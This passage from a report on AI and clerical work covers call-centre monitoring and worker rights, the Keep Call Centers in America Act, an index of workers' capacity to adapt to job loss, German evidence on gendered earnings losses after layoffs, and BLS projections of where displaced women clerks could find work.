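The effect on workers depends on what employers do with the scores. Partnership on AI's *Major Themes and Findings* says some employers used the scores only for coaching, so workers could ignore advice that did not fit the call. Others fed them directly into performance evaluations. An agent who spends 20 minutes calming a bereaved customer may then get a poor score for speed, with no chance to explain.

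Several surveys link monitoring with worse conditions. Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024) found that American workers who reported more intensive monitoring also reported more anxiety, more pressure to work at an unsafe speed and more injuries. A 2023 survey of call-centre workers by CWA and researchers at Cornell and McMaster universities linked many AI tools to greater stress and lower job satisfaction, but found that some improved jobs by adding to agents' skills. Workplaces that are already stressful may monitor more, so neither survey proves that the software caused the harm.

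Thompson (2026) reports in *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* that interpreters at the American company LanguageLine have complained of heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout as the company introduces AI. Unpredictable schedules are especially hard on people with children or other care duties, most of whom are women. Goldman, Coan and Gallagher Robbins (2026) write in *AI and Emerging Risks for Women Workers* that software that measures time on task can penalise a pregnant worker for breaks her employer has already agreed to.

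*Collective Voice and Worker Well‐being*, by O'Brady and Doellgast, found that effective bargaining and activism by union officials could reduce call-centre workers' emotional exhaustion by making monitoring fairer and more focused on helping them improve. The study combined data on 1,894 American workers with interviews and focus groups. In 2000, the Communications Workers of America (CWA) won time away from the phones and limits on electronic surveillance after an 18-day strike at Bell Atlantic, now Verizon.

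European workers have stronger legal rights. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of its works council, a body elected by staff, before introducing equipment that can monitor staff behaviour or performance. European works councils, which represent a multinational's staff across several countries, have a right to be informed and consulted about decisions that affect more than one country, but they cannot veto a new system.

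Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their voices or faces, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may not use software to detect anger in an agent's voice, but the ban does not clearly cover software that scores a written transcript. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI at work, although several states have passed narrower rules.

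### Laws on call-centre automation

Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act on 29 July 2025. The Senate referred it to its commerce committee (U.S. Senate, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, 2025). It has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

The proposed Keep Call Centers in America Act would require companies to tell customers at the start of a conversation if they are dealing with AI, and to transfer them immediately to a person in the United States on request. A company planning to move call-centre work abroad would have to give the government 120 days' notice. It would then go on a public list and be barred from applying for new federal grants or guaranteed loans for five years (Office of Senator Gallego, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section*,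 2025).

These penalties apply to moving work abroad, not to automating it, so a company that replaced 500 agents in Ohio with software would not go on the list. The right to a human agent would preserve some jobs, but only as many as were needed to handle customers' requests for one.

Spain passed a law creating a similar right in December 2025. Large companies and suppliers of basic services such as electricity must let customers speak to a person instead of an automated system if they ask. The law gave companies a year to comply, so its effect on employment is not yet known.

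Philippine call-centre workers could lose work under the American bill even if it slowed automation, because a customer who asked for a person would reach an agent in the United States. The TELUS contract also includes commitments on bringing work back to Canada. Few of the Philippine workers belong to a union, and the contracts at Verizon and TELUS do not cover them. Some of the jobs that North American unions protect from automation may therefore be taken from clerical workers abroad who have less bargaining power.

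## What losing a clerical job costs and where displaced women could go

A union contract can delay the loss of a clerical job, but it has little effect on how well a woman recovers from it. A payroll clerk loses little if she finds similar work within a month, but she may never make up the lost earnings if she spends a year unemployed and then takes a worse job. Her recovery depends partly on her savings, skills and age, and partly on which other jobs are growing.

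### How the adaptive-capacity index works

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. These occupations employ 95.9% of American workers. The index has four components:

- savings: the typical worker's wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debts such as credit-card balances
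- skills: how closely the occupation's skills and activities resemble those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones
- local jobs: how many jobs per square mile there are in the areas where its workers are
- age: the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

Manning and Aguirre converted each component into standard deviations above or below the average and gave all four equal weight:

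**Average = (savings + skills + local jobs − share aged 55 or over) / 4**

They then ranked the occupations by this average. A final score of 14 means an occupation's workers have, on average, more adaptive capacity than 14% of American workers.

Suppose a clerical occupation scores −0.8 on savings, −0.2 on skills, −0.4 on local jobs and +0.6 on the share of older workers, which is subtracted. Its average is −2.0/4, or −0.5. If its workers had enough savings to score +1.2 instead, the average would rise to 0, although they would be just as old and live in the same places. Weighting the four measures equally therefore implies that savings can fully make up for age.

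The skills component also ignores pay, so similarity to a badly paid job raises the score for secretaries as much as similarity to a well-paid job of the same size and growth.

### Who combines high exposure with low capacity

Manning and Aguirre combined their index with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. They called an occupation's exposure high if it was in the top quarter, a score of at least 46%, and its capacity low if it was in the bottom quarter. Both cut-offs weight each occupation by the number of people it employs.

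The Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, published the main results in January 2026. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, count 37.1 million workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt, and 6.1 million are in occupations with low capacity. About 86% of the 6.1 million are women.

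| Occupation | Exposure | Capacity score | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 50% | 15 | 157,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Legal secretaries | 75% | 37 | 155,000 |
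| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

Office clerks and financial analysts have the same exposure score but are near opposite ends of the capacity ranking. Savings explain much of this pattern. Of the four components, savings correlate most strongly with exposure (0.59), because many highly exposed professionals are well paid.

The 86% figure implies that about 5.2 million women and 0.9 million men are in the most vulnerable group. If women hold 47% of the jobs in the sample, that is nearly 8% of working women and about 1% of working men. This gap is much wider than in most estimates based on exposure alone, because the capacity cut-off removes nearly all the professionals.

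The abstract of Manning and Aguirre's forthcoming book chapter gives smaller numbers: 34.7 million highly exposed workers, 23.9 million with above-median capacity and 3.3 million with low capacity. It covers 300 occupations instead of 356. These figures are probably older, because Manning and Aguirre presented a draft under a different title at an NBER workshop in September 2025, and one web address for the smaller figures resembles that title. But the abstract is undated, so they could come from a later revision.

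The 86% share of women applies only to the group of 6.1 million. The chapter abstract doesn't give the share of women among the 3.3 million, but that group is probably mostly female too, since it also consists largely of clerical and administrative workers.

### How much depends on the cut-offs

Small changes in the definitions can halve the number of vulnerable workers. General office clerks, medical secretaries and insurance sales agents score 22, 23 and 24 for capacity, just inside the bottom quarter, and together they number 3.8 million. If "low capacity" meant the bottom fifth instead, the group would shrink from 6.1 million to about 2.3 million. Raising the exposure cut-off from 46% to 51% would remove office clerks and payroll clerks, leaving about 3.4 million. Receptionists are just outside the group, but few people would say they are much better placed than office clerks.

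The broad pattern is more reliable than the count. *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026) rebuilt the index with public data on local jobs and found a correlation of 0.47 between exposure and capacity, close to the original 0.50. This checks the calculation, but not whether people in low-scoring occupations recover more slowly.

In *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”* (2025), a response to the workshop draft, the economist Dimitris Papanikolaou questions several of the index's components. He points out that it excludes homes, where many households keep most of their savings. He would also prefer weights based on evidence of what helps people withstand job loss. His research with colleagues on American workers between 1980 and 2010 found that labour-saving technology reduced the earnings of younger and older workers alike. If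 language models have similar effects, the index may give too much weight to age.

Like the exposure scores, the index gives everyone in an occupation the same score. A 30-year-old office clerk in Chicago with a year's pay in the bank scores 22, and so does a 61-year-old clerk in a small town with no savings. The 86% therefore reflects who holds these jobs and does not show that a female secretary would recover more slowly than a male one.

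The share of workers in the vulnerable occupations varies modestly by place. In 90% of American metropolitan areas and smaller urban centres, it is between 3.1% and 5.2%. The highest shares are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. If a university in a college town cuts clerical jobs, its secretaries may have few other large offices to apply to.

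### What women and men lose after a layoff

The best evidence on whether women recover more slowly comes from Germany. Illing, Schmieder and Trenkle (2024), in *The Gender Gap in Earnings Losses After Job Displacement*, used social security records to follow 31,806 women and 48,849 men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs or closures between 2002 and 2012. All of them were aged 24 to 50, had a partner and had worked for their employer for at least two years. The economists matched each person with a similar worker of the same sex who had kept their job:

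**Loss = change in the matched worker's earnings − change in the displaced worker's earnings**

They then compared women and men twice, first including all the displaced women and then giving more weight to women whose jobs had resembled the men's in pay, hours, industry and size of workplace.

| | Men | All women | Women from jobs like the men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss of yearly earnings over about four years | 26% | about 26% | about 35% |
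| The same loss in euros | 9,400 | 6,200 | about 11,900 |
| Loss of full-time daily pay after five years | 7% | about 7% | 14% |

After a layoff, women as a whole lost the same proportion of their earnings as men. But they had more often worked part-time or in low-paying industries, and people in such jobs usually lose less. Women who had held jobs like the men's lost about a third more than the men, and the gap widened from 5 percentage points just after the layoff to about 15 points five years later.

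Neither comparison is specific to clerical workers. The adjusted one gives most weight to women who worked full-time for relatively good pay, often in industries that employ few women. A part-time secretary probably has more in common with the average woman in the sample, so "women lose a third more than men" is a poor estimate for the typical displaced clerk.

Older clerks may do worse than these figures suggest, because the German study excluded anyone over 50. Manning and Aguirre cite American research in which displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find another job than those aged 35 to 44. In the United States, women aged 55 to 64 are more likely to do clerical work than women in their early twenties.

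The German layoffs also had many causes. A secretary whose employer goes bankrupt can apply for the same job elsewhere, but this is harder if other employers are cutting secretaries too.

### Part-time work, children and commuting

Many German women moved into part-time work after losing a full-time job, which men rarely did. Some took "mini-jobs", which paid at most €400 a month for most of the period. Working part-time was partly a choice, although childcare may have limited women's options. Among displaced workers who registered as looking for a job, 98% of men said they wanted only full-time work, and women who had held similar jobs were 11 percentage points less likely to say this.

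Women lost more pay than men from similar jobs even when they stayed in full-time work, so part-time work cannot explain the whole gap. Illing and colleagues attribute about 18% of the full-time gap to women moving to employers that pay everyone less. When they included part-time workers, part-time work and mini-jobs accounted for only about 6% of the gap in daily pay. That estimate relies on how much pay men lost when they went part-time, and very few men did.

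Mothers of very young children lost around 60% of their earnings, while fathers lost less than men without children. Mothers whose youngest child was three or older lost much less, and by the teenage years the gap between mothers and fathers had almost disappeared. Among people without children, women lost only 3.9 percentage points more than men. Even that gap may be too high, because the records miss children born while their mother was out of work, so some of the women counted as childless were probably mothers.

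However, most displaced clerical workers would not have a baby at home. Only 3% of the displaced women in the German sample had a child of kindergarten age or younger. For a clerk in her fifties, caring for elderly parents or a sick husband may matter more, but the study did not measure this.

Commuting explains little of why some displaced women lost more than men. Displaced women as a whole had commuted 30 km on average and took new jobs almost 8 km closer to home, while men's commutes hardly changed. But the women who lost more than men were those who had held jobs similar to the men's, and they did not shorten their commutes.

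Women also spent less time looking for work and applied for lower-paid jobs. Illing and colleagues conclude that women's own decisions about work probably explain at least part of the gap, but they could not measure how much employer discrimination contributed. Women who expect employers to turn them down may also apply for lower-paid jobs.

### Clerical jobs to 2035

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects office and administrative support to shrink more than any other major occupational group. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts a 4.0% fall between 2025 and 2035, while total employment grows by 3.5%. Some of the steepest falls are in the following occupations, from BLS's *Fastest declining occupations*.

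| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Change by 2035 | Median yearly pay in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word processors and typists | 40,400 | −34.4% | $49,280 |
| Switchboard operators | 35,400 | −26.0% | $38,630 |
| Data-entry keyers | 131,800 | −25.5% | $41,340 |
| Order clerks | 78,900 | −17.5% | $46,170 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 159,600 | −15.9% | $58,260 |
| File clerks | 76,200 | −15.8% | $43,600 |

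These occupations are now small and together would lose about 108,000 jobs. A 4% fall among the 16.4 million office and administrative workers counted in January 2026 would be about 660,000 jobs, so most of the losses would come from larger occupations that shrink more slowly.

The projected decline averages only 0.4% a year, less than half the rate since 2007. Employers could achieve it without dismissals, as with secretaries in the 1980s and 1990s. If clerical employment kept falling by almost 1% a year, about 1.6 million jobs would disappear by 2035. BLS acknowledges that nobody can precisely predict the effects of a new technology ten years ahead, and it revises its projections every year. Its forecast for clerical jobs in the 1980s was much too high.

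### Where displaced clerks could go

None of these sources has data on where displaced American secretaries and clerks find work. Many would probably change occupation immediately, since 40–50% of displaced workers in the German study did.

BLS expects private healthcare and social assistance to add 2.2 million jobs by 2035, or 37% of all new jobs. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports that 847,300 of the new jobs will be for home health and personal care aides. That is more than the projected loss of clerical jobs, but only about half of what the loss would be if the decline since 2007 continued.

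These jobs pay much less than most clerical work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, median annual pay in May 2024 was $34,900 for home health and personal care aides and $47,460 for secretaries and administrative assistants. A secretary who became an aide at those rates would lose $12,560, or 26%. That is about the same percentage loss as the average in the German study, but her pay might never recover. Manning and Aguirre cite research in which displaced workers who moved to less skilled jobs had permanent earnings losses, while those who moved to more skilled jobs caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned.

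Nursing pays far better, with a median of $93,600 in May 2024, but a clerk would have to qualify first. If training takes three years and she earns nothing during it, she gives up about $142,000 in pay at the secretary's rate. As a nurse she then earns $46,140 a year more, so she breaks even after just over three years of nursing, before counting tuition. This is a good investment at 25, but a clerk who starts training at 57 would break even at about 63, and she would need savings or a partner's income until she qualified.

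Shorter training can also help. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* uses records of more than 1.6 million periods of publicly funded US job training from 2012 to 2023. It compares people from AI-exposed occupations who trained with similar people who received only job-search help. Training raised earnings by about $1,470 a quarter. People from less exposed occupations gained more, and those who trained for AI-intensive work had a 29% lower return. Much of the training took place before language models reached offices, when demand for clerical and computing skills may have been stronger.

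### Are the new jobs exposed too?

Moving to another office job is the easiest change for many clerks, but the new job is often exposed to the same software. Medical secretaries, for example, have grown in number because healthcare is growing. The Daily Herald reported in May 2026 that, excluding them, employment in a group of AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 1.6% for the second year in a row, while total employment rose by 0.8%. A displaced secretary might therefore find work in a clinic. But medical secretaries have a slightly higher exposure score than general secretaries (62% against 59%), and their numbers will keep growing only if clinics continue to need more staff to book appointments and maintain records.

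This is also a problem for the capacity index. Its skills component gives an occupation credit for resembling other large occupations, even if AI could also do much of their work. Weighting by projected growth only partly corrects this, because an occupation that BLS expects to shrink by 4% still counts for 96% of its present size.

Care work is much less exposed to language models, and healthcare support has only about average exposure to robots. An OECD index compares AI's abilities with those each job requires. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports that AI falls furthest short of what jobs require in community and social services, followed by legal work and education. If AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level on the OECD's scale, exposure would spread well beyond clerical work, including to computing and mathematical jobs.

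Clerks may have to choose between better pay and a job less exposed to automation. Computing and finance pay more than most clerical jobs but are also highly exposed, while home care is less exposed but pays less. Nursing pays well and is in strong demand, but few clerks could qualify quickly.

BLS now publishes AI exposure categories alongside its projections, partly to help people plan careers. According to TechInformed, BLS combined three measures of what AI could do with records of how people use Claude and Microsoft Copilot. The categories range from low to very high and rank occupations relative to each other, so a job could stay in the "low" category even as AI became able to do more of it, if other jobs' exposure rose faster.

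### Will workers adjust as they did before?

Sam Manning, who helped create the capacity index, expects the change to be slow. He told Route Fifty (*Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds*, 2026) that new technologies have taken several decades to reach their full productivity, because institutions change slowly and people need time to learn when a tool is reliable. A slow change would let more clerks stay in their jobs until they retire and give young women time to choose other careers.

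Papanikolaou and his colleagues found that companies that adopted AI increased their total employment. Demand for an occupation fell less, or even rose, when AI could do only a few of its tasks, because workers could spend more time on the others. But demand fell when AI affected most of the tasks. Papanikolaou compares that case to automatic telephone exchanges. Payroll and data-entry clerks seem more like telephone operators than like the economists he imagines handing their expense reports to AI.

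He also warns that the workers who gain may not be the ones who lose. In his research on 1980 to 2010, technology that raised demand for an occupation slightly reduced the earnings of people already in it, while newcomers earned more. Rising employment among medical secretaries, for example, could hide losses among experienced secretaries who lack the skills clinics now want.

Manning and his Brookings colleagues also caution that most of the evidence behind their index comes from local layoffs, after which people could look for work in occupations that were still stable. If AI affects secretaries, receptionists and bookkeepers at the same time, a displaced secretary's prospects may depend less on her savings and skills than on how many jobs are available. Many young women who might once have become telephone operators found work as typists, but typing and the office jobs most like it are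 now shrinking too.

Manning and Aguirre mention childcare, which has little exposure to AI but could become less secure if many displaced clerks moved into it. Unless demand grew as fast as the number of applicants, employers would have less reason to raise pay, so office automation would also hurt the women already working in childcare.
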